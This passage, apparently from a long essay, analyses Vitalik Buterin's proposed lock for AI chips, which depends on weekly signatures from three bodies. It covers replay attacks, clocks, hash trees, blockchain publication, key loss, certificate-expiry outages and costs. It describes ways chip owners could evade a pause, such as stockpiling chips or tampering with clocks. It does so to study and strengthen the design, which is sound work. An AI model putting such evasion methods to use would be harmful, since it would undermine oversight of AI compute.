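If every AI chip in the world had this fallback, total computing power would fall by 99%, the upper end of Buterin's range. This would be safer than a 99% cut that left 1% of the chips running at full speed, because those chips would be enough to train a leading model of early 2026. To get the same computing power from throttled chips, a developer would have to connect nearly all of the world's 20 million. But throttled chips can still hold a finished model in memory and run it slowly. If their memory and network links stay fast, the owner can also copy the model to hardware without the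 lock.

Some Nvidia software already reduces performance gradually when a licence is missing. The software divides one of the company's graphics processors among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, and each machine needs a licence. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes. Programs that use CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which most AI software runs, then slow down, and after 24 hours they stop working. The slowdown gives operators most of a day to notice the problem and save their work.

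A machine that has a licence but loses contact with the licence server can run for longer before it slows down. In newer documentation, Nvidia gives it seven days at full capability by default, and full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid licence. That grace period is sensible for a paying customer with a network fault, but adding it to a weekly licence would double the longest wait for a pause from one week to two. The chips could instead slow down during the last day of the licence, which would give a warning without delaying the stop.

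Nvidia's rules also show why the starting balance matters. The 20 minutes begin when the virtual machine starts, so a user could presumably avoid the slowdown by restarting it every 19 minutes. Restarting would not help with Petrie's blocks, because the allowance returns to zero.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest what they call a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a "bill of rights" for chip owners. It would allow some uses of a chip after its licence expired. The chip could still work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or run programs that the authorities had already signed as safe. A hospital could keep using its image-analysis program through a pause, and because the same exceptions would apply to every chip, nobody would have to grant individual exemptions.

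But besides checking a signature, the chip would need to confirm that its cluster is small. It would have to verify which chips are connected and how much data can leave the group, since an owner could otherwise join many small clusters into a large one. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because owners would have little reason to install an update that closed a useful loophole, and the baseline has to work without anyone's continuing permission. For an emergency switch, a fixed drop to 1% seems the better compromise, since it leaves owners some use of their chips and doesn't require judging what the chips are running.

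### One licence for each chip

Petrie designed the firmware version for US export controls, under which a regulator approves some owners and refuses others, so each licence identifies a single chip. In the hardware design, the licence need not identify the chip, but it is issued for a nonce from one block and works only on that block.

If a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the authorizer would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If three bodies had to sign every licence, each would have to sign at that rate. Buterin's plan, by contrast, requires three signatures a week in total.

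If each chip requests its own licence, the authorizer can also refuse some chips and not others, as with the chip-specific licences in the CNAS design. A regulator could use this against stolen or smuggled chips, but the signing bodies could also use it to shut down one company or country. Requiring all three bodies to sign makes this easier, because any one of them could block a licence alone. To prevent this, a global signature must not be tied to a chip's identity or to a nonce that only one chip has produced, but every chip must still be able to tell this week's signature from last week's.

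## How one signature could cover every chip at once

Buterin wants device-independent signatures, which every chip with the lock would accept, so that nobody could keep one device running without keeping all the others running. Existing licence designs instead aim to control chips individually. Petrie lists the use of one licence on thousands of chips as an attack on the firmware design, so each licence carries one chip's identity number. O'Gara and colleagues compare licences to temporary passwords, which a regulator could withhold from stolen or smuggled chips.

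Leaving out the identity number is easy, but preventing owners from replaying old signatures is hard. Suppose a chip has no clock, sends nothing out and accepts the same signatures as every other chip. Its owner leaves it switched off for a year and saves each week's signatures as the bodies publish them. When a pause begins, the owner switches the chip on and feeds in the saved signatures in order. The chip receives the same data as if it had been running all year, so it runs despite the pause.

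A nonce prevents this, but a signature on one chip's nonce works only on that chip. Designs that require fresh signatures therefore tend to need a separate one for each chip, and the bodies could discriminate by refusing to sign for some chips.

Engineers face a similar problem when a device reports to a distant computer which software it is running, since the report might be old. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, lists three remedies: a trustworthy clock, a nonce, or a "tick" that a central source sends to everyone at intervals.

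The tick is the closest to Buterin's weekly signature, and its fullest treatment is *Epoch Markers*, a draft standard by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026). They warn that an attacker on the network can replay or delay a genuine tick, and note that a signed tick containing one requester's nonce can't be reused. Operators of ordinary devices usually want the ticks to arrive on time, but during a pause the owner of an AI chip would want them delayed, and the owner controls everything that reaches the chip.

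Nobody seems to have published a full solution for AI chips. The constructions below are new combinations of published parts. No one has built them or tried to break them, so they may have flaws beyond the obvious ones.

### A week number and a trusted clock

The bodies could sign a week number. In week 30, each of them signs the message "week 30" and publishes the signature. The chip checks the three signatures and compares the number with its own clock. It runs until the clock reaches week 31, then stops unless it has the next set. Old signatures are useless to a chip that comes out of storage, because its clock has kept running. Nothing has to leave the data centre, and the weekly message is only about 200 bytes if each signature takes 64 bytes, a common size. Quantum-resistant signatures would need several kilobytes.

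This scheme depends on a clock that the owner cannot change. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the owner cannot read or alter, but the IETF notes that the only clock is often outside it. An owner who could stop the clock in week 30 could run the chip indefinitely on that week's signatures.

A quartz clock is accurate enough, since an error of 20 parts per million adds up to less than an hour over five years. But the clock needs a battery to keep time while the machine is off, and the quartz crystal usually sits outside the chip, where an owner could replace it with a slower one. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks to detect tampering. For example, the chip can halt if it has completed a week's worth of cycles, about 10¹⁵, while the calendar clock has advanced only three days. This comparison works only while the chip is on, so it would not reveal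 that someone had stopped the calendar clock during storage.

If the battery fails or someone removes it, the chip has to get the date from outside. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol for devices that start without a set clock. The device sends a 32-byte nonce to a time server, which returns a signed message with the time and a margin of error. The signature also covers the nonce, so the server must have signed the message after the request. The chip would have to discard its nonce after a few minutes, or the owner could obtain a signed message before a pause and deliver it months later.

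The time servers would then hold some of the power that Buterin wants to remove. A server could refuse to answer one company's chips, but requests need not identify the chip, so the company could send them through somebody else. A server could also give a favoured user a false date, which would keep the last signatures valid for that user throughout a pause. In Ladd and Dansarie's method for exposing dishonest servers, a device links its requests to several servers so that contradictory answers become evidence. But here only the favoured user would have the evidence, with no reason to publish it. Requiring several servers to agree on the date would be a better defence.

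### Signatures that each chip can use once

A chip without a real-time clock could accept each week's signatures once and add a week of clock cycles to its allowance. It would store the number of the last week it accepted and reject signatures for that week or any earlier one. The chip needs memory that its owner cannot reset to an earlier value, such as the one-way fuses in Petrie's firmware design, but it does not need to send any data. Birkholz and colleagues list a similar rising counter as one of their types of tick.

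This works well for a chip that runs day and night. By the time a pause starts, the chip has used every signature issued so far, so it stops within a week.

A chip in storage has used none of the weekly signatures. Suppose it leaves the factory in week 0 and stays in its box for 52 weeks, and then a pause begins. The owner can give it the signatures for week 1, then week 2, and so on up to week 52. Each set is genuine and new to this chip. Together they take up about 10 kilobytes and keep the chip at full speed for 52 weeks, the full length of a one-year pause. The chip can't skip to the latest week, because the owner decides which signatures it receives.

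Idle time has the same effect on a smaller scale. A chip that is on for 80% of the year has about ten unused weeks left at the end. New chips also sit idle before they are installed. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 4–8 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in operation. If these had been idle for ten weeks on average, they could have run for an average of ten weeks into a pause.

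A government that expected a pause could leave 100,000 new chips in a warehouse for a year. It would lose a year's use of them, but during the pause it could run a cluster about the size of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra while almost everyone else's chips stood idle. The factory can limit the problem by setting each chip's counter to the current week, so that a chip never gets more weeks of running time than have passed since it was made, but unused weeks can still build up after that.

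### One signature on everyone's random numbers

The bodies could also use nonces but sign them all together:

1. Each chip generates a nonce, and its owner sends it to a collector.
2. The collector hashes every nonce, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left. The structure is called a hash tree, and the last hash is its root.
3. The three bodies sign the root.
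4. Each chip receives the signatures and the few hashes it needs to work out the root from its own nonce. If the answer matches the signed root, the chip runs for another week.

With four chips, A, B, C and D, chip C needs only the hash of D's nonce and the joint hash for A and B. It hashes its own nonce, combines the result with D's hash, then combines that with the joint hash for A and B to get the root. A different nonce at C would give a different root.

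Ladd and Dansarie use the same tree structure so that a time server can answer many requests with one signature. The number of levels in the tree grows slowly with the number of chips. A tree for 60 million chips has 26 levels, so each chip would need 26 hashes of 32 bytes, or 832 bytes in all. The bodies would make three signatures a week to cover all chips worldwide, whereas Petrie's hardware design needs two billion signatures a day for a million chips.

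Less data would also leave the data centre. Petrie estimates the output of nonces at about 10 kilobytes, which may worry owners who keep their machines offline for security. If each chip first combined the nonces from its security blocks in a small tree of its own, it would have to send only 32 bytes. Each block would then have to compute about ten more hashes if the chip had 1,000 blocks.

In this design, an owner who stores a chip can save up at most a week of operating time, as long as the chip allows only one unanswered nonce at a time.

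However, the signature covers only the chips in the tree, which may not include every chip in the world. A collector could leave out one company's nonces and shut that company down while everyone else carried on. During a pause, the bodies could sign a tree that contained only a favoured user's nonces. The tree could even contain a single nonce, which would make the signed root an ordinary individual licence. Secretly signing a selective tree is worse than secretly signing a week number, because a leaked signature on "week 31" would start every chip in the world, whereas a leaked root would be useless to anyone whose nonces were not in the tree.

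The design is therefore all-or-nothing only if nobody can exclude a nonce. Submitting nonces anonymously would help. The IETF mentions Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. A collector could not then pick out one company's nonces, unless the network address revealed their source. But a favoured user would still tell the collector which nonces to include.

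To prevent that, each chip would need proof that the tree contained every nonce submitted by the deadline. Owners could post their nonces to a public log that anyone can write to, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the collector had used them all. If the collector left out even one, no chip would accept the tree. For 60 million chips, the nonces would take up about two gigabytes a week, or far less if each data centre combined its nonces into a tree and posted only the root.

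### What publication on a blockchain adds

With week numbers or one-use signatures, nothing forces the bodies to publish what they sign. If all three agreed, they could announce a pause and privately send the next week's signatures to one army. Buterin's optional proof of publication on a blockchain would make this harder. The all-or-nothing property depends on that proof if all three bodies might collude or someone might steal all three keys. The 3-of-3 rule is enough to preserve the property as long as at least one body refuses to sign in secret and keeps its key safe.

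Mouallem, Eyal and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, use proof of publication to stop participants in a financial protocol from revealing their decisions early. For an AI chip, it could work like this:

1. The chip stores a checkpoint, which is the latest block it has verified, and generates a random challenge.
2. The owner posts a hash of the challenge on the blockchain.
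3. The owner gives the chip the headers of all the blocks from the checkpoint to the one with the challenge, plus a set number of later ones. A header is a short summary that contains the hash of the previous header.
4. The chip checks that the headers link up, that the challenge is there, and that the bodies' signatures appear no more than a week before it.

The block containing the challenge must be newer than the challenge, so it shows the chip roughly how long the blockchain has become. A chip taken out of storage during a pause would find no recent signatures on the blockchain and would stay off.

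In theory, this resolves the conflict between freshness and non-discrimination. Each chip has its own random number, but the number only establishes the date, and anybody can post it. The permission itself is the same for every chip. A data centre could post one root for all its challenges instead of a separate entry for each chip. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds, so a one-week limit would be 50,400 slots. If the signatures were four days old, the chip would receive only three days' worth of cycles.

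But the chip gets the blockchain's contents only from its owner. An owner who could create a private branch could start it just after the last genuine signatures and post the challenge there. The chip would then treat those signatures as current. Colluding bodies could also put secret signatures on a private branch. Mouallem and colleagues assume that no participant can create a private branch after a sufficiently recent checkpoint.

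That assumption has some support on blockchains like Bitcoin, where adding a block takes an enormous amount of computing. *Ekiden* (2018), a design for running confidential programs on trusted hardware, gives an example in which the owner must show 80 blocks within 1.6 times the period they normally take. An attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power would need about 2¹¹² hash calculations to forge them, while an honest proof would fail only about once in 500,000 attempts. At Bitcoin's rate of one block every ten minutes, an honest owner would normally need about 13 hours and would have about 21. The chip would need to measure elapsed time reliably, but it wouldn't need to know the date.

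On Ethereum, people called validators deposit money and vote on blocks. A chip could check their votes without processing every transaction, as programs called light clients do. Nethereum's *Beacon Chain Light Client* describes a committee of 512 validators that signs recent block headers and is replaced about every 27 hours. A chip would therefore have to verify about six handovers a week. According to a document in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals series, a dishonest supermajority of a committee could make light clients accept a false header, and might even take control of later committees. The document proposes punishing members who sign such headers.

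But punishment requires evidence. According to *What can be skipped in an accountable Casper FFG light client*, combining the records of two users who saw conflicting branches can prove misbehaviour. If only a favoured user's chips receive the false branch, nobody else can make the comparison.

Storing chips is a problem here too. Validators who have withdrawn their deposits still have their old keys, and can use them to sign an alternative history with little to lose. Corpus Core's *Threat Model* says that a light client must therefore sync regularly to a trusted checkpoint. A chip stored for a year would need a new checkpoint from somebody. Ethereum's guidance, *Weak subjectivity*, says this requires little trust, because the trust matters only if a majority of validators conspire.

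The problem is harder for a chip lock, because the supplier of the checkpoint may be one of the conspirators. If the signing bodies or the chipmaker supplied it, they could give a favoured user a false one, and the proof of publication would fail in the situation it was meant for. The proof would not make a secret exemption impossible, but it would make one harder to arrange, because more people would have to take part.

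### Whether anyone could still be singled out

The bodies could hardly stop a published signature from reaching a particular country, because anyone can copy its 200 bytes and pass them on by radio, memory stick or telephone. A country is easier to cut off if its chips must also send out nonces, because someone could block the nonces on their way to the collector or the blockchain.

Having to get online every week is a weak safeguard against governments extending the lock to consumer hardware. Buterin expects the annoyance to discourage them, but receiving a message this small would cause a laptop owner little trouble.

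Separate keys would make it easy to single out a group of chips. Petrie recommends different authorization keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief with one key could unlock only one batch. But if a whole batch went to one customer or country, the bodies could sign for every batch except that one. Buterin's rule gives some protection against theft because a thief would need three keys, so every chip could use the same three keys. Someone who stole all three, though, could unlock every chip in the world. In Petrie's hardware design, the public keys are a permanent part of the circuit, so inspectors could take apart a sample of chips and check that the keys were the same.

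The chipmaker could also exempt some chips from the licence check. With Petrie's firmware design, the maker could sign a version of the firmware that lacks the check and restrict it to the identity numbers of one army's chips. A government could order this, or a dishonest employee could do it. A device-independent signature would not prevent this, because the altered chips would no longer need one. Petrie's hardware design largely does, since its firmware only carries messages to and from the security blocks. With a firmware lock, the chip could also require the three bodies to sign every new version, so that the maker could not act alone.

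Cryptography can't affect a chip made without the lock. Buterin would rely on random inspections, and Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips. If 1% of all chips lacked the lock, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such chip. But an army that wanted unlocked chips would keep them away from the inspectors, so the sample would have to come from the factories. The inspectors would therefore need to know about every production line.

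Buterin worries most about armies. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from any safety rule. Such exemptions would easily weaken a shutdown order that relied on law alone, and he thinks a lock in the hardware would make them difficult. This holds for chips that already have the lock, because an army could not exempt them by decree on the day of a pause. But the law requiring the lock could exempt military purchases from the start. An army would then have to order its unlocked chips in advance, perhaps years before a pause, which would give inspectors time to find them and other governments time to object.

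## Accidental shutdowns and other failures of the signing system

Every chip with Buterin's lock would need the same set of signatures to keep running, so one missing signature would stop them all, whether a signing body had decided on a pause or lost its key.

| Failure | Effect under a 3-of-3 rule | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A body misses its deadline | All chips stop | The late signature |
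| A body refuses to sign | All chips stop | A change of mind |
| A body ceases to exist | All chips stop | A successor that holds the key |
| An attack shuts down a body's offices or computers | All chips stop | A second site with a copy of the key |
| A body loses its key | All chips stop | A spare key that the chips already accept |
| Thieves steal all three keys | Chips can run through a pause | New keys in every chip |
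| A data centre loses its network connection | The chips there stop | Delivery on a memory stick |
| The lock itself has a flaw | Affected chips reject genuine signatures | New firmware, or new chips if the flaw is in the circuit |

Attackers might also want to destroy keys. Petrie warns that someone who destroyed all of them would disable the chips permanently. Under a 3-of-3 rule, destroying every copy of one body's key would be enough.

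### How many signatures to require

Suppose each of the three bodies has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, or about one miss every 19 years, and that their misses are unrelated. Under a 3-of-3 rule, chips need all three signatures every week, so a year without a shutdown takes 156 successful signatures. The chance of that is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 85.5%, which leaves a 14.5% chance of at least one shutdown a year.

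Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips stop only if two bodies fail to sign in the same week. For each pair, the chance is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. There are three pairs and 52 weeks, so the chance over a year is about 0.016%.

Under 2-of-3, however, a thief needs only two keys. If thieves had a 1% chance of holding each key, their chance of being able to forge a permission would be one in a million under 3-of-3 and about one in 3,400 under 2-of-3.

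| Rule | Chance of a missed week in a year | Keys needed to forge a permission | Refusals needed to start a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.5% | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.016% | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 4 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00005% | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of bodies, so with three bodies, any protection against accidents makes forgery easier. A 4-of-5 rule protects against both accidents and forgery better than Buterin's rule does, but a pause would need two bodies to refuse to sign, and someone would have to find five suitable bodies instead of three.

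The International Association for Cryptologic Research used a 3-of-3 rule for its 2025 election. It divided the key to the results among three trustees and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost their part, and nobody could read the result, according to the association's statement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025). Heise's *WTF* reports that the association started a new election and decided that two of the three keys would be enough in future. Such a rule would be harder to change on chips that permanently contain the three public keys.

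### Why the bodies might fail together

The 0.016% figure depends on the bodies failing independently. A one-in-10,000 chance each week of an event that stopped two or more of them at once would add about 0.5% a year, over thirty times as much as the independent failures. Extra bodies would not help if the same event stopped them too.

Signers that run the same software could all fail because of the same bug. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly publish random numbers, runs a k-of-n system called drand. Drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records that in December 2020 the group tried to expand from 18 computers to 22, any 12 of which would be enough to produce the numbers. A bug stopped the ceremony for redistributing the key, but drand kept publishing random numbers. Its status page showed 100% uptime over the 90 days to 28 February 2026, which is evidence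 that many organisations can keep a joint signing system running.

However, *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw in the software that could have let one dishonest operator recover the key that the whole group was supposed to guard together. A June 2024 release introduced the flaw, and a line-by-line review missed it. A member reported it eight months later, in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg says nobody had exploited it on any major installation, because an attack would have been obvious.

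The member who found the flaw was writing a separate version of the software. This is a good argument for having each signing body use its own program, written by a different team. Separate programs would cost more, but a single mistake would be less likely to affect all three bodies.

The programs that check signatures can also fail together. In September 2024, many computers on Filecoin, a data storage network, could not verify drand's random numbers. IsDown's *Outage in filecoin* (2024) traces the problem to a software library update that made the computers reject valid signatures. The incident lasted 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Filecoin incident* (2024). A faulty firmware update could do the same to every AI chip from one manufacturer, so the manufacturer should try each update on a few chips first. Locked chips would also need to be able to install the repair.

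An AI chip that compares a signed week number with its own clock could stop if that clock is wrong, even when the signatures and software are fine. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* warns that a virtual machine may similarly appear unlicensed if its clock disagrees with the licence server's.

New firmware can't fix a flaw in Petrie's security blocks, and the blocks add thousands of parts to each chip that could fail. If a chip had 10,000 blocks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would have a block fail. Manufacturers would need to build in spare circuits that take over from a failed block without giving attackers a way around the working ones.

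### A pause that one body can prolong

Under a 3-of-3 rule, a body that starts a pause can continue it for as long as it likes. Buterin intends a pause of one to two years, but nothing in his lock enforces that limit. The other two bodies cannot restart the chips, even if they agree that the danger has passed. The third might honestly disagree, or it might be under pressure from its host country's government. It could also use the stopped chips to bargain for something unrelated.

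A 2-of-3 rule would remove this power, but a body that saw a real danger would then have to persuade another before the chips stopped. One compromise would let a single body pause the chips for a month, after which two signatures would be enough to restart them. Each chip would need a reliable clock to measure the month. A chip that had already spent a month in storage would accept two signatures immediately, so two dishonest bodies could secretly provide signatures to an owner who had stockpiled chips.

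Alternatively, a chip could unlock itself once its clock showed two years without a licence. This would cap the length of a pause and make the chips usable again if a body disappeared or lost its key. But an owner could then unlock chips by leaving them in a warehouse for two years. It is therefore hard to build a limit on the length of a pause into the chip without giving owners a way to avoid the pause altogether.

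### Three certificates that expired

Many products already stop working when a signed permission expires. The permission is usually a certificate, a signed file that marks a public key as valid until a stated date. Several companies have accidentally cut off their customers by letting a certificate expire.

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services because a certificate had expired in software from its supplier, Ericsson. The failure lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report on the investigation by the British regulator Ofcom. IT Pro's *O2 outage* puts the number at 32 million. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program and had not told O2 of the risk. Finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages, because reconnecting everyone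 at once could have overloaded the network. Ofcom found that O2 could not reasonably have done more to prevent the failure.

Five months later, most add-ons for the Firefox browser, small programs that give it extra features, stopped working. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons relied on one certificate from Mozilla, the browser's maker. The certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, and the failure affected millions of users (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*). Mozilla's server teams knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement, but they had reason to think that browsers ignored the date. The browser teams may not have realised that Firefox still checked certificates of this kind.

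Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where the company kept its master key offline, and the team needed several attempts to make the right certificate. Mozilla began sending out the fix in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6–12 hours after that. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

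Chromecasts, Google's devices for playing online video on a television, took longer to repair. The second-generation model and the Chromecast Audio relied on a certificate issued in March 2015, which expired on 9 March 2025, according to Cyber Security News. Google (2025) began to distribute a fix on 13 March and declared the problem solved on the 17th. Its updates did not include the number of affected devices. Owners who had tried to fix their Chromecasts with a factory reset could not set them up again until they had a new version of an app, which reached the last of them on 20 March.

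Operators of AI chips might make the same mistake. If someone restarted a working cluster that uses Petrie's hardware lock while the signing system was down, the cluster would lose any remaining running time and lock immediately.

In all three cases, the company could have renewed the certificate in time, but the people able to renew it did not know they needed to. A weekly signature would be harder to forget, because the staff would practise the procedure 52 times a year. But over ten years, which is how long Google's certificate lasted, the bodies would have to meet about 520 deadlines and could fail at any of them.

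### The jammed safe

The closest working parallel to Buterin's signing bodies is in the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the addresses are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the master key in safes at two sites in the United States. About every three months, its staff and trusted volunteers from several countries hold a ceremony at one of the sites, where they use the key to make another three months' worth of signatures.

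On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff could not open one of the safes. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, reports in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that they discovered the fault during routine maintenance. The Register (2020) describes a locksmith lying on the floor for two full working days to drill out the lock. In *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020), Kim Davies, the head of IANA, announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start about three days late.

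Internet users would not have noticed the delay, because the organisation holds its ceremonies well before anyone needs the signatures. It also had a complete replica site in Virginia and could have moved the ceremony there. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, noted that the postponement was the first in ten years. A system that required weekly signatures and had no spare signatures or second site would have stopped every chip if its deadline had fallen during those three days.

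The pandemic was a greater threat, because it affected everyone at once. ICANN had chosen volunteers in different countries to make collusion harder, and now they could not travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without a ceremony the signature checks would begin to fail in July. The plan was to hold a normal ceremony if possible, otherwise one with only US-based volunteers, and failing that, one with only local staff. As a last resort, ICANN would have stopped signing and asked network operators everywhere to turn off the checks. Buterin's system could not have this last resort, because the owner of an AI chip must not be able to turn off the check.

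Seven people held the key signing ceremony on site while the volunteers took part remotely, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Staff had received the volunteers' access credentials. When ICANN was planning this, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. In an emergency, the signing bodies could likewise have to choose between letting the chips stop and putting the keys in fewer hands.

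### Backup keys and replacement keys

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of each key, far apart from one another. This protects against fire and forgetfulness, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal. A body could instead divide its key into five parts, held at different sites, and let any three produce its signature. If each site failed in 0.1% of weeks, independently of the others, site failures would make the body miss only about one week in 100 million. The chips would still need signatures from all three bodies, so each body could still start a pause. This handles technical faults better than a 2-of-3 rule, but it doesn't help if a body refuses to sign.

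Replacing a key is slower. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the organisation generated its newest master key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. The wait gives computers time to adopt the new key, and lets IANA switch early if something happens to the old one. Many computers accept a new key automatically after detecting it with the old key's signature for 30 days. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the computers that send it data on this had adopted the new key. If 5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 failed to adopt a new key, about a million would stop on the day of the change.

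This procedure cannot replace a key that a body has already lost, because the body has to sign the new key with the old one. Each AI chip would therefore have to leave the factory with a spare public key for each body. In Petrie's hardware design, the spares would have to be part of the circuit, like the main keys.

If any two of the three bodies could approve a new key for the third, they could replace the key of a body that was refusing to sign and end any pause without its consent. This rule for replacing keys would in effect turn a 3-of-3 system into a 2-of-3 system, even though the chip would still check for three signatures.

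Spare keys are less useful after a theft. The chips would need a message telling them to reject the stolen key, and a chip owner who planned to use that key could block the message.

### Signatures in advance

ICANN responded to the pandemic by making nine months of signatures in advance instead of three. If the international bodies did the same for AI chips and gave the signatures to the chips' owners, the bodies could not pause the chips until the nine months had passed.

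Each week of advance signatures delays a deliberate pause by a week. With four extra weeks, chips can keep running for five weeks after a decision to pause, instead of one. With 13 extra weeks, a developer could finish a three-month training run after the bodies had decided to stop it.

A grace period has the same drawback, but it can make accidental shutdowns much less likely. With a one-week grace period, the chips would stop only if signing failed two weeks in a row. Under the 3-of-3 rule, that would lower the yearly chance of a shutdown from 14.5% to about 0.05% if misses were unrelated. But many real faults last through more than one deadline, and a lost key would cause a miss every week until someone replaced it. One extra week would have covered the failures at O2 and Mozilla and the jammed safe, but not the whole Chromecast repair.

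ICANN avoided the delay by keeping the extra signatures in secure storage and releasing them on the normal schedule. A signing body could do the same with, say, eight weeks of signatures at a second site. If its main key became unavailable, it could release one set a week while it prepared a spare. If it wanted a pause, it would release nothing. A thief who stole the stored signatures of all three bodies could run chips for those eight weeks, but could not create signatures for later weeks.

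Signing in advance works only if the bodies already know what they will have to sign. They can sign "week 31" in week 23, but not a nonce that a chip has yet to generate. Designs that collect fresh nonces from the chips are therefore harder to protect against a failure at a signing body.

The bodies could also renew the licences earlier. If they signed a seven-day licence every day, one failed attempt would leave six more before any chip stopped. A pause would still take effect within seven days, though the average wait would rise from three and a half days to about six and a half. Early renewal and stored signatures together seem the best protection against short faults, since neither lengthens the maximum wait.

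### Slowing down or failing open

In June 2025, Google had a failure that resembled a fault in a worldwide lock. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces the company's report. Before Google's cloud services answer a request, a program called Service Control checks that the customer is authorized. An update to the rules that contained blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program everywhere. Engineers switched off the faulty part within 40 minutes, but in one large region so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

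Google promised to make the program fail-open, so that requests would go through if a check broke down. That suits a company mainly worried about interruptions. But an AI chip with a fail-open lock would keep running whenever no signature arrived, and its owner could defeat the lock by unplugging a cable. The lock must therefore be fail-closed, so that the chip stops without a signature, and the signing bodies must supply signatures reliably.

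A gradual slowdown is a partial substitute. Suppose chips ran at 90% speed on the first day after a licence lapsed, 80% on the second, and so on down to zero on the tenth. Owners would lose 0.6 days of computing in a three-day fault, instead of three. In a real pause, they would get an extra 4.5 days' worth of computing, spread over nine days. That trade-off is fairly good if the dangerous training run still needs months, but poor if it is nearly finished.

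The chips could also stop at different times. Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user. When the first checks failed, Mozilla sent out an instruction to skip the check while some users were still unaffected. AI chips must not accept such an instruction. But if they stopped at random times over a day, only about 4% would stop in the first hour, and the bodies might be able to issue the missing signature before the rest stopped.

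Staggering would also help the electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the 12–16 million in operation at the end of 2025 would use 12–16 gigawatts, the output of a dozen or more large nuclear reactors. If they all stopped in the same minute, grid operators would have to handle a sudden drop in demand, and later a sudden rise when the signatures arrived.

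### What a one-week accident would cost

One way to estimate the loss is to ask what it would cost to rent the stopped chips. The following illustration assumes a price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent and a lock on every chip sold by the end of 2025:

20.2 million × $2 × 168 hours = about $6.8 billion

If only the 12–16 million in operation are counted, the loss is $4.0–5.4 billion. If the world's stock reaches 60 million by the end of 2026, a week-long outage would cost about $20 billion at the same price. An outage as long as O2's would cost about $0.9 billion on the original figures.

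If every missed week stopped the chips for seven days, the 14.5% yearly risk under the 3-of-3 rule would mean an expected loss of about $1 billion a year. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the expected loss would be about $1 million a year, as long as the bodies failed independently.

The rental price leaves out the harm to people who depend on the chips. Hospitals that use AI to read scans and banks that use it to detect fraud would have to work without it. Some organisations would discover only then that a service they used ran on AI chips. According to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018), when O2's network failed, London's public transport timetables and some National Health Service trusts also had problems, as did customers of SoftBank in Japan, which used the same Ericsson software.

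The failure could also slow its own repair. Google could not post a public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the services that had failed. The signing bodies' communications and repair tools, including any AI models their engineers normally used, would need to work without the locked chips.

Owners would also want to know who would compensate them for an accidental shutdown. IT Pro reports that O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. Many international organisations are immune from lawsuits, so owners might have nobody to claim from unless the agreement that set up the lock provided for compensation.

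## How well the lock could resist tampering

The owner of a stopped chip has physical access to it and loses money every hour it is off. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a one-year pause would cost about $17,500 for each H100-equivalent, so owners would profit from any way of unlocking a chip for less than that. During a real pause they might pay far more, because computing power would be scarce.

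Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter. O'Gara and colleagues use the term for protection that some attackers, but not all, lack the budget to break, and reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to break. Tamper-evident hardware shows when someone has altered it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to tampering automatically. For chips, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives a range of reactions from deleting stored secrets to permanent self-destruction.

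### Who would attack it

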